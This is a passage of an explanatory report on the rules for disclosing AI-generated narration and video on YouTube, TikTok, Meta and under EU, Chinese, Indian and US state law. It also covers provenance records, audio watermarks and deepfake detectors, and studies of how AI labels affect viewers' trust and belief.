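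The version in use in October 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, still exempts clones of the creator's own voice but no longer lists clones of other people's voices among its examples of what must be disclosed. The general rule now covers AI that meaningfully alters or generates "photorealistic content", a term that doesn't clearly cover voices. However, creators must still disclose anything that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't say, and YouTube says its list of examples is incomplete. A cloned celebrity narrator therefore still needs disclosure. The rule is less clear for a clone that viewers wouldn't recognise, such as the voice of an actor who offers it for hire in the ElevenLabs library, because few viewers would think that any particular person had spoken the words, even though the actor never did.

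YouTube's upload form leaves unclear whether creators must disclose a lifelike AI narrator. MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* (2026), a comparison by a video production company, reproduces the form's wording. Creators must say whether they used AI to make a real person appear to say or do something, to alter footage of a real event or place, or to generate a realistic scene that never happened. For the peasant video, the answer is no. But according to a note on the form, the duty to disclose includes "realistic sounds or visuals made or edited with AI", and a cautious creator could take that to cover the narrator.

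MiniMatters concludes that YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose basic AI narration paired with original content. YouTube's help page doesn't mention such an exemption, and neither of its lists includes designed voices. MiniMatters' reading is still the more natural one, because the note only explains the existing question. Creators don't have to disclose using AI to write a script, even if no one has checked the facts, because YouTube counts it as production assistance.

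### What changed in May 2026

YouTube used to put most AI labels in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. Videos about sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance could get a more prominent label on the player. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced a single format for realistic AI content. The label appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. For animated or clearly unrealistic content, any notice stays in the description.

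The label's prominence now depends on how realistic the content looks, and the announcement doesn't mention sensitive subjects. A video with a designed voice giving blood pressure advice over stock footage would probably have no label.

YouTube also began to label videos automatically when the creator hasn't answered the question about AI and its systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use". The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) notes that the company didn't specify its technical methods. The October help page refers more broadly to content that YouTube's systems detect as AI-generated, which could allow labels based on sound, but YouTube hasn't announced that it looks for synthetic narrators.

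Creators can usually remove a label they think is wrong, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools, YouTube added the label after a manual review, or the file's C2PA metadata (a standard record of how a file was made) identifies it as AI-generated. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose AI content, YouTube can remove their videos or drop them from the programme that shares advertising income. YouTube says the label alone doesn't affect recommendations or a video's eligibility to earn money.

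### TikTok and Meta

TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, include sound in their disclosure rules. When TikTok launched its label for creators in September 2023, its policy covered AI-generated content with realistic images, audio or video. Meta's rule, announced in February 2024, covered photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. Based on this wording, the maker of the peasant video would have to disclose a lifelike narrator on TikTok or Facebook, but probably not on YouTube.

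*AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that TikTok's label reads "AI-generated content" and Meta's now reads "AI info". It also reports that in May 2024 TikTok became the first video platform to read C2PA data in files made elsewhere and label them automatically. Viewers can't tell from either label whether software made the voice, the pictures or both.

### What voice software must do in the EU

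Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on two groups. Providers, the companies that make AI systems or sell them under their own name, must mark what the systems produce so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must tell the public about deep fakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

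The marking duty covers synthetic audio, including speech, whether or not the voice resembles anyone. It exempts systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Text-to-speech software probably doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if it only reads out the words it receives, because the Commission's test also considers the type of media and the style. Turning written text into the voice of an elderly professor changes both. However, the Commission hasn't expressly ruled on designed voices, since its example of speech that needs a mark is a realistic imitation of a specific person.

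The Commission exempts tools that help disabled people communicate, such as a custom voice for someone who can no longer speak, if the tool only converts that person's own words. It also treats AI translations of text as exempt, but doesn't say whether dubbed voices are.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), so the duty now applies to both. Audio files made before 2 August don't need marks.

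Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for marking audio with both digitally signed data attached to the file and a watermark that listeners can't hear. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the Commission's web page *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. Viewers can't detect either mark without special software, so a deployer who owes them a disclosure can't rely on the marks to inform them.

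### Is an original voice a "deep fake"?

The AI Act requires deployers to tell viewers when content is a deepfake. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition is wider than the everyday sense of an imitation of a real person.

In the European Commission's view, content meets the "existing persons" condition if it resembles someone who exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed, even though a literal reading would leave out a voice that copies nobody. The Commission also includes realistic AI personas, and personal characteristics such as a voice, under "persons". An imaginary professor of medieval history could plausibly exist, so his voice would pass this part of the test, but a talking mouse's voice would not.

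Disclosure is required only if the voice also falsely appears authentic. The Commission considers authenticity to include whether real people were involved. A viewer who believes a historian is speaking is therefore mistaken about the voice's authenticity, even if the maker did not intend to mislead. The maker has to consider what the likely audience expects, including children, older people and others who may be easier to deceive.

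By contrast, the Commission gives AI voices for fictional characters, such as those in audiobooks, as an example of what doesn't count as a deep fake when there is no deception about who the narrators are. This could help a channel that makes it obvious that software is speaking, but would be of little use to one that introduces its narrator as a professor.

The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "existing", which matters in a law that imposes fines, but the wide reading better fits the law's purpose, since an invented doctor can mislead patients as badly as an imitation of a real one. Under the Commission's reading, the narrator of the peasant video is probably a deep fake if the video presents him as a real expert. It is much less clear whether a plain, anonymous narrator would count, and a court might reject the wide reading.

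### Does a spoken script count as text?

Deployers' second duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, public health, consumer safety, and scientific or cultural developments that people may want to debate. A script about blood pressure would qualify, but one about peasants in winter might not.

A voiceover begins as a written script, but viewers hear it. The European Commission defines text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read, and audio as a signal that they can hear, including speech. These definitions are for the marking duty, and the Commission doesn't expressly apply them to published text. But it also describes published text as available to a large number of "potential readers", which suggests that a voiceover is audio, not text.

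The result would be strange, because someone who posts an AI-written article about blood pressure on a website would have to label it, but might not have to if a synthetic voice read the same words in a video. A transcript or full captions could restore the duty to label, because viewers can read those. A court could avoid the problem by deciding that a script remains text however the audience receives it. That would suit the purpose of the law, but it would stretch the meaning of "text".

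Even published text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The public should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

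This is the only part of Article 50 that gives a publisher a reason to check facts, and it doesn't apply to deep fakes. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a newspaper podcast in which cloned voices of the regular presenters discuss the news. The newspaper would have to label that audio even if an editor had checked every sentence.

### Who must label, and how

Under the AI Act, a channel owner is a deployer only when acting professionally, but earning regular income from videos is enough to count as professional. People who make deep fakes purely for their own amusement don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. Professionals outside the EU must label deep fakes they post on the globally accessible internet. The duty therefore covers a content farm in Vietnam, though an EU authority may find it hard to collect a fine from one. YouTube isn't a deployer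 of a video that it only hosts.

Viewers must get the disclosure by the time they first see or hear the content, without opening menus or using special tools. A line in the expanded description would probably not meet this requirement. A notice at the beginning of a video isn't enough if people are likely to miss the beginning.

Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories to the code must put the label in the content itself unless the platform can overlay one. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, spoken notices are for cases where a visible label isn't possible, so a video would normally need a visible label even if only the voice is synthetic.

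The Commission allows deployers to use a platform's own labelling tool if the result is clear enough. YouTube puts its label for long videos below the player, not on the picture, so a cautious maker would also add one to the video itself.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €200,000 would face a maximum fine of €6,000.

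### Changing one fact at a time

The table starts with the original peasant video and changes one thing in each row. The EU answers follow the Commission's interpretation and assume that the maker earns money from the channel.

| Version of the video | Disclosure on YouTube | Label for viewers in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Designed voice, AI script, stock footage | probably not | uncertain, but likely if the narrator seems to be a real expert |
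| Clone of a celebrity's voice | yes | yes |
| Clone of the maker's own voice | no | probably |
| Realistic AI footage of a village | yes | probably |
| AI-generated cartoon | no | not for the pictures |
| Human actor reads the AI script | no | probably not |

The two systems differ most clearly over makers who clone their own voices. YouTube exempts them, presumably because they aren't attributing words to anyone else. The European Commission asks whether the recording would falsely appear genuine. Its examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff, with nothing to suggest that the executive objected. A European creator who clones her own voice to save time could therefore follow YouTube's rule and still break EU law. She could argue that her viewers aren't misled about anything important, since the opinions and the voice are hers. The Commission's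 test considers the content as a whole, so this argument might succeed, but she couldn't rely on it.

Disclosing that a celebrity's voice is cloned doesn't make the clone lawful. The Commission points out that the maker must also comply with data protection law and national laws that protect people's voices and images. A singer who never agreed to narrate the peasant video could still object to a clearly labelled clone.

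Realistic footage of a medieval village could count as a deep fake because it depicts places and events that could have existed. The Commission allows a less intrusive disclosure for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, but the ordinary rules apply to works that are both creative and informative, so a history documentary would rarely qualify. The Commission doesn't regard a science programme as a deep fake if its presenter walks in front of a clearly illustrative AI animation of retreating glaciers.

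Further rules apply to advertisements. According to Rijo, Google's advertising products have had a setting for declaring AI material since July 2026. He also cites an Austrian industry guide which found that under EU law the agency, not its client, usually has the duty to label. The Commission similarly considers that a company isn't a deployer if it commissions an advertisement and leaves the decisions about AI to the agency. AI-written advertising copy doesn't usually count as public-interest text, but it can if it makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability.

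The last row of the table would have applied to Virelox, the company that hired actors to read political scripts that seemed to be partly AI-generated. YouTube doesn't require disclosure of AI-generated scripts, and the actors' voices were real. In the EU, the scripts would need a label only if a court treated the spoken words as text.

### China, India and two American states

China has the widest of these rules. Rijo reports that its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden data on AI-generated images, audio and video. They cover synthetic human speech even if the voice doesn't resemble a real person's. For audio, providers can add a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. For video, they must put a notice on the opening frame and near the player. People who upload AI-generated content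 must also declare it. The peasant video would therefore need a label on a Chinese platform.

India's rules, issued in February 2026, are narrower. They apply to audio and video that seem real and portray a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. A designed professor might qualify as a portrayal of a person, but a narrator who is only heard over footage of fields is less likely to. Audio that qualifies must begin with a spoken disclosure. An earlier draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that minimum.

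New York's law applies only to advertisements, but it covers voices that most other rules miss. It requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI creation that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any identifiable performer. The definition includes audio performances, so a designed voice in a video advertisement seems to qualify. Audio-only advertisements are exempt, so the same voice could be used in a radio advertisement without disclosure. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

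According to Rijo, a California statute prescribes wording for such notices, similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer". He doesn't list the state among the places where some advertisements already had to carry labels in November 2026. The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is more like the EU's marking duty. It requires the makers of widely used AI systems to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to let users add a visible one, but it doesn't require the maker of the peasant video to add one.

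### Should every synthetic voice need a label?

A rule requiring a notice on every synthetic voiceover would at least be easy to understand. Makers know whether they used a text-to-speech program, but they may not know whether an imaginary professor resembles an "existing" person or what an unfamiliar audience will assume about him. The rule would also tell viewers when a voice is synthetic, which, judging by the listening tests, they often can't hear for themselves.

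A rule requiring disclosure of every synthetic voice would also cover the invented doctors on health channels. Their voices may not imitate a real person, but they still make the advice seem to come from an expert. If that false impression causes the harm, exempting original voices makes little sense.

Accessibility is a serious objection to a universal disclosure rule. Someone who has lost her speech and narrates her videos in a synthetic version of her own voice would have to disclose the synthetic voice on every video, and viewers might infer her disability. The EU exempts assistive tools from its requirement for hidden marks, but the exemption doesn't expressly cover labels for viewers. A universal rule would need its own exemption, preferably one that didn't require people to prove a disability to platforms such as YouTube.

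Disclosure also takes work. MiniMatters warns organisations that they will need staff time to decide what to disclose for each video, and that some may not want an AI label associated with their work. Even specialists can find the rules confusing. MiniMatters tells creators to describe their use of AI and name the software in an animated video's description, whereas YouTube's help page exempts animation and other unrealistic content from disclosure. A simple rule about voices would reduce some of this work, but it would also apply to many teachers, translators and small charities that now have nothing to declare.

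Broad rules can also put labels on content that nobody needs to be warned about. Rijo reports that Meta's "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, appeared on genuine photographs that had only been retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording within two months. Labels for synthetic voices would raise similar problems. If a historian records a ten-minute lecture and uses a clone of her own voice to correct one date, a synthetic-voice label on the video would be true but mostly misleading. The rule would need a threshold, which would bring back some of the complexity the rule was meant to remove.

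Finally, viewers could not use the label to judge whether to believe the video. The European Commission's code says disclosure is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not about "the trustworthiness of the content". A rule requiring disclosure of every synthetic voice would apply to a carefully checked lecture with a synthetic narrator but not to an invented news story read by an actor.

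A more limited extension would be easier to defend. It could require makers to disclose a synthetic narrator whenever they give it a human name, a title or a profession, even if the voice resembles no real person. This would cover the fictitious doctors but not most dubbing, teaching and ordinary narration. A rule for scripts could follow the EU's editorial exception. The maker of an AI-written video about health or politics would either name a person who had checked the facts or disclose that AI wrote the script, whether the narrator was synthetic or human. Dishonest makers could still name a reviewer who had checked nothing, but viewers, journalists and regulators could then question that person.

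## Can software mark or detect synthetic speech in a video?

Disclosure rules rely on makers to declare that a voice is synthetic, and some won't. Software can look for other evidence by reading a signed record attached to the file, searching the sound for a hidden watermark, or looking for traces that speech generators leave by accident. Records and watermarks are strong evidence when they are present, but many synthetic voiceovers have neither. A program that looks for traces can analyze any recording, but it sometimes labels human speech as synthetic.

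### A signed record of how the file was made

The signed record follows a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. C2PA (2025), in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, describes how the record works. For the narration of the video about medieval peasants, the steps would be:

1. The voice software writes "assertions", which are statements about the file. One of them must list actions such as "created" or "edited".
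2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and adds it as another assertion.
3. The voice company signs the record with a digital certificate, much as a website proves its identity to a browser.
4. Anyone with a checking program can later recalculate the hash, verify the signature and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted organisations.

If the maker cuts a single pause from the narration, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports C2PA can write a new record for the finished video and list the narration as one of its components. With any other editor, the link to the voice company is lost. Social media platforms also make copies of each upload in different sizes and qualities, and often discard the record when they do.

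The record therefore works only if the voice company, the editing software and the platform all support it. A missing record is not evidence that the narrator is human, because ordinary editing can easily remove the record from a synthetic voiceover.

### A watermark in the sound

A watermark is part of the sound itself, so it doesn't depend on data attached to the file. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a system from Meta and its research partners. A neural network called the generator takes in the speech and produces a faint signal of the same length, and the program adds the two:

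marked speech = original speech + watermark

People tend not to hear a faint sound when a louder one has the same pitch at the same moment, so the generator learns to hide the watermark beneath the speech. A second network, the detector, is trained alongside it. During training, the program replaces short stretches of the marked speech with unmarked speech, silence or another recording, then applies an edit such as filtering or added noise. The detector estimates how likely it is that the watermark is present, 16,000 times per second of audio. Because both networks learn from the detector's mistakes, the generator learns to produce watermarks that survive such edits.

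By default, AudioSeal averages these estimates over the whole recording and reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5, so it could miss a short synthetic passage. If a historian records nine minutes of a lecture and uses a synthetic voice for the tenth, the average will be about 0.1. The estimates for individual moments would still reveal the passage. In tests with one marked second in a ten-second clip, the stretch the detector identified overlapped almost perfectly with the marked second.

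Google's SynthID adds a watermark to a spectrogram of the sound and then converts the spectrogram back into audio. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* states that all speech from that model carries the watermark. ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in June 2026, starting with speech generated by free users. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* says that the company planned to extend the watermark to all customers and its dubbing service during July, and that audio it generated before June does not have the watermark.

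A detector can read only the watermarks it supports, even when companies use the same watermarking technology. ElevenLabs says its free detector can't read the SynthID watermarks of Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the partners the detector covers, but not ElevenLabs. According to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*, the SynthID checks in Google's Gemini, Search and Chrome can't yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks either.

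With watermarks, the voice company has to add the mark and give others a way to detect it, but the editor and the platform don't have to do anything to preserve it. A negative result from one detector means only that it found no watermark from the companies it covers. The narration could still be synthetic speech from another company, from before the watermark was introduced, or from an open model that someone ran without a watermark.

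### From the voice software to YouTube

Suppose the peasant video's narration starts with both a signed record and a watermark. The maker cuts some pauses, speeds up the reading, adds lute music and exports the video. YouTube then compresses it, and someone else downloads and reuploads it. The watermark is much more likely to reach the final copy, because the record survives only if the software at every step supports it.

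Cutting doesn't remove AudioSeal's watermark from the remaining speech. San Roman and colleagues' detector also found it in 99% of clips played at 1.25 times normal speed, and in all clips after MP3 or AAC compression. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) reports similar results for several common compression formats. In Juvela's tests, the detector found the watermark in 99.9% of clips with added noise, but in only 82% with added room echo. Of these edits, adding noise is the closest to adding background music, although music under narration may be louder and more continuous. Each figure is for a single edit, but a published video has usually been through several.

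ElevenLabs says its SynthID watermark survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type (Fletcher, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*). The announcement gives no detection rates.

Some newer AI-based sound processing can destroy watermarks, even when nobody is trying to remove them. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, point out that software for storing, transmitting and cleaning up audio already uses it routinely. A video maker who only wants clearer sound could therefore lose the watermark. Both papers propose sturdier designs, but these can't protect watermarks in files that have already been published.

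### Looking for traces

A classifier looks for traces of synthetic speech in the audio, so it doesn't need a record, a watermark or the cooperation of anyone involved in making the video. Developers train it on many human and synthetic recordings, and it then scores each new recording. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program reports synthetic speech. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more synthetic voices. A negative result means only that the program didn't find enough of the traces it had learned to recognise.

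Some of those traces come from the processing rather than the synthetic speaker. San Roman and colleagues tested a classifier that could perfectly separate ordinary human recordings from recordings with AI-generated passages. They then converted the human recordings into spectrograms and used a vocoder to turn them back into audio. On the hardest set, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, and it flagged 19% of the human recordings as AI-generated. A detector might also flag a historian's own voice if she used AI software to clean up the recording.

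New generators can also leave traces that were not in a classifier's training data. ElevenLabs says its AI Speech Classifier works only on speech from the company's older models. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* cites a test on fakes that circulated in 2024. Leading audio detectors scored about half as well on that test, by a standard measure, as they had on earlier datasets.

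Detectors trained more recently do much better. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with more than 100,000 clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The synthetic clips came from ten TTS systems, including those of ElevenLabs and OpenAI. The organisers applied changes that happen in production, such as background music, compression and small speed changes, to both human and synthetic clips.

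Each detector's score was its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic clips it misses equals the share of human clips it wrongly flags. The best team achieved 5.10%. An older, freely available detector scored 42.6%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The team that led the practice round scored 1.27% there, on English clips from six mostly older systems, but 5.67% in the final. The final had newer voices, but also more languages and heavier processing, so the newer voices explain only part of the increase.

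Training on realistic material helps detectors recognize synthetic speech. For *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of human and synthetic speech from four media platforms. Existing detectors did much worse on unfamiliar material, but after training that included some of these recordings, the average equal error rate was 3.54%.

The highest scores come from a benchmark run by the speech-testing company Podonos. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the October results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Their own company's detectors came first, and each made three errors on 4,524 English clips, an accuracy of 99.93%. Of the 28 systems tested, 13 scored at least 95%, up from two in May. But nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

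The benchmark is easier than a real soundtrack in some ways. Its clips average 4.8 seconds, and the human speech comes from three well-known public collections that developers may have used in training. Most companies also ran their own detectors and submitted the results, though Podonos kept the correct labels private. The RADAR results are probably a better guide to how detectors perform on videos with music and several rounds of compression.

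### A small error rate on a large platform

The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listening game was right 94.5% of the time overall, far more often than the players. It did worse on speech from systems that predict speech tokens (83.7%) and from diffusion systems (84.7%), which also turn noise into speech. If a platform used a detector with a 5.5% error rate on a million human-narrated videos, the number of wrong labels would be:

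1,000,000 × 0.055 = 55,000

The 5.5% figure combines false alarms with missed fakes, so it isn't a measured false-alarm rate. The Podonos results list false alarms separately, so readers can do the same calculation for individual products.

| Detector | Synthetic clips missed | Human clips flagged | Wrong labels per million human-narrated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
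| deetech.ai | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% | 24,000 |
| Pindrop | 3.7% | 6.2% | 62,000 |
| Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% | 537,000 |

Reality Defender's figures cover only the 83% of clips it accepted. All the figures depend on the threshold each company chose, and a platform could choose a stricter one.

Even with a 5.5% error rate, a detector could be right most of the times it flags a narrator as synthetic. Suppose again that one narrator in five is synthetic. Among a million videos, the detector would correctly flag 189,000 synthetic narrators and wrongly flag 44,000 human ones. Its flags would be right 81% of the time, compared with 33% for a listener as accurate as Müller and Choong's players. That might be accurate enough for choosing videos for a person to review, but automatic labeling would mark 44,000 human narrators as synthetic.

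Long videos create another problem. A ten-minute narration is as long as 125 of the Podonos clips. If a detector checks each stretch separately with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999^125 ≈ 12%

A platform could label a video only when the detector flags most of the narration. By this calculation, that would prevent nearly all of these errors, but the actual reduction may be smaller because one unusual voice could trigger many errors in the same video. The platform would also miss a short synthetic passage in an otherwise human reading.

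### Synthetic sound over real or animated pictures

A check that looks for realistic AI pictures can miss a synthetic voiceover. The peasant video uses genuine stock footage, so an image detector would correctly find no AI images, even though software produced all the narration. A cartoon with the same narrator could also pass, because its pictures aren't realistic.

Software can check a video's soundtrack separately from its pictures. According to an explainer by the marketing news site PPC Land, Google's Gemini can detect a watermark in the audio between ten and twenty seconds into a video while finding none in the pictures. YouTube hasn't said that it checks narration this way, but The Next Web reports that YouTube's automatic labelling system can read SynthID watermarks, so it might detect narration made with Google's software.

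YouTube also lets people request the removal of deepfakes of themselves. In May 2026, this system covered faces, and The Next Web expected it to cover cloned voices later in the year. That would help a historian whose voice someone had cloned, but it wouldn't apply to a designed voice that doesn't imitate a real person. According to the same article, Meta uses C2PA signals to label AI content, so synthetic narration without a C2PA record would need another check.

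Even software that detected synthetic speech perfectly couldn't always determine whether YouTube requires disclosure. Creators don't have to disclose a clone of their own voice, and software can't tell from the sound alone whether a cloned voice is the uploader's own.

### The origin of the sound and the truth of the script

A signed record, a watermark and a classifier can all provide evidence of where a voice came from, but not of whether the script is true. C2PA says its records don't establish whether the information in them is "true", only whether it is intact and comes from a trusted signer. If the peasant script gives the wrong year for a famine, the narration can still have a valid record and an intact watermark. If an actor reads an invented news story, all three checks can correctly show no synthetic speech.

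C2PA lets video makers add their own statements, such as one that a named historian has checked the script. Software could confirm who signed the statement, but not whether the historian had checked the script.

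## What do AI labels do to viewers' judgement?

Viewers usually believe an AI label, and many trust a message less when it has one. Labels don't make viewers better at telling true claims from false ones, and may make them slightly worse. Most experiments on labels have used still images or written text. A few have used short voice recordings, but none of the experiments described below tested a label on a ten-minute narrated video.

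Whether a label works depends on its purpose, so each purpose needs its own test. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a framework for policymakers and platforms, distinguishes labels that explain how something was made from labels that warn it may mislead. People also hope that labels will protect human work and discourage careless producers.

| Aim | Result that would show success |
|---|---|
| Inform viewers about origin | More viewers judge correctly whether a voice is synthetic, on labelled and unlabelled videos alike |
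| Lower belief in false content | Viewers believe fewer false claims and just as many true ones |
| Protect trust in human work | Viewers recognise human work as human and don't trust it less |
| Deter careless producers | Producers upload fewer unchecked videos |

### Labels on voices

In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues had 200 people rate recordings of short extracts from novels, read by either humans or ElevenLabs clones. The researchers labelled each recording "human" or "AI-generated", sometimes wrongly. Listeners preferred the human voices, but they also preferred voices labelled "human". They rated clones labelled "human" above human readers labelled "AI-generated", so the label affected ratings more than the actual voice did. The experiment used only a few voices, and the clones came from a model two generations older than Eleven v4.

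In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, a 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society, Fan and Liu also asked listeners what they would do. They told 27 adults at a Chinese university that every recording was AI-generated and 26 others that every recording was human, but both groups heard a mixture. Each person listened to four short messages in different emotional tones, including requests for donations and personal advice.

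The group with the "human" label gave trust ratings about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to donate, and rated their willingness to follow advice 15 points higher out of 100. The effect on trust was more than twice as large for angry messages as for happy ones, so it may be weaker for a calm documentary. With only 53 participants, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

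ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising* reports a similar effect in advertising. SiriusXM Media's audio agency and a neuromarketing firm played advertisements for invented brands to 1,300 Americans. When the researchers told listeners to expect AI voices, trust fell by 27%, and it fell as much for human voices as for synthetic ones. Listeners did no better than chance at telling the two apart, though 60% said they could do so confidently. ContentGrip doesn't explain how the study calculated the 27%, and the agency has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes audio advertisements.

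Kipp and colleagues, like Fan and Liu, compared an "AI" label with a "human" one, so part of the difference may come from the "human" label improving responses. Most platforms don't label human narrators. These voice studies also measured opinions of the speaker or brand and willingness to act, not whether listeners believed particular facts.

Cristobal and colleagues asked viewers of the PaperTok research videos whether knowing about the AI had changed their opinion. Of 100 members of the public, 36 said they trusted the videos less, 55 said it made no difference and 5 said they trusted them more. The other four hadn't known that AI was involved. Of the 18 researchers, 12 said they trusted the videos less. People can't always tell what has influenced them. The videos also had AI-generated scripts and pictures, so the answers don't show how many people objected to the synthetic voices.

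### Wording and design

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, showed 911 people social media images with one of ten label designs or no label. All ten made people more likely to believe that an image was AI-generated. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image had the strongest effect. However, participants most trusted a longer label modelled on Content Credentials, the C2PA record of how a file was made. It scored 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for the least trusted design. People who trusted a label also tended to trust the platform displaying it, so labels may have less effect on viewers who already distrust YouTube or TikTok.

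*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people saw more detailed labels on AI images as more transparent, but the added detail did not change their engagement with the content.

The best wording for a label depends on its aim. Gamage and colleagues cite research in which people most consistently associated "AI-generated" with content made by AI, while "Manipulated" and "Not Real" worked better for misleading content. But the wording doesn't always change how viewers respond. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users real and AI-generated news images and asked whether each event had happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in an AI image by 9.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and "Misleading" lowered it by 9.3.

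Viewers may therefore treat any label as a general warning. If so, a notice that only the narrator is synthetic could also make them doubt the script, even if a historian wrote it.

A label also has to be noticeable to have an effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held discussions with 18 social media users in Europe and the United States. Most said AI labels had played little part in their time online, and some had never heard of them. In the researchers' later experiment, participants read an explanation of the label before seeing it in the corner of each image. An unexplained label below a YouTube player may well have less effect.

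### Persuasion and false claims

Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't necessarily make it less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

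The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

The researchers had corrected any factual errors in these messages, so the result doesn't show how a label would change the effect of a false message. It is encouraging for honest producers, because a label didn't stop an accurate argument from persuading people. The study also used policies that few people had strong views on, and its messages were text, without a voice that might have prompted a stronger reaction.

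Fake videos can influence even viewers who doubt them. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* in which AI-generated videos reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake and a crudely edited video both scored low for credibility but still left viewers with a false belief.

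Even explicit warnings may not fully protect viewers from a deepfake's influence. Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement* summarises University of Bristol research in which a deepfake still affected the judgement of viewers who said they believed a warning that it was fake. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation whether or not AI had made them, while fake text alone did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the harm.

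A history video with an anonymous narrator doesn't usually show a politician in a scandal, so its errors may affect viewers less. Still, these studies suggest that a platform can't stop a false video from influencing viewers just by labelling it.

### Accurate content that loses credit

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels help people separate true claims from false ones by showing 24 social media posts to 1,354 people. Half the posts had human-made images, split evenly between true and false claims. The other half paired true and false claims with AI images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images.

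People correctly rejected false claims illustrated by AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′, the measure of discrimination used in the listening tests, was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. The difference was only just statistically significant.

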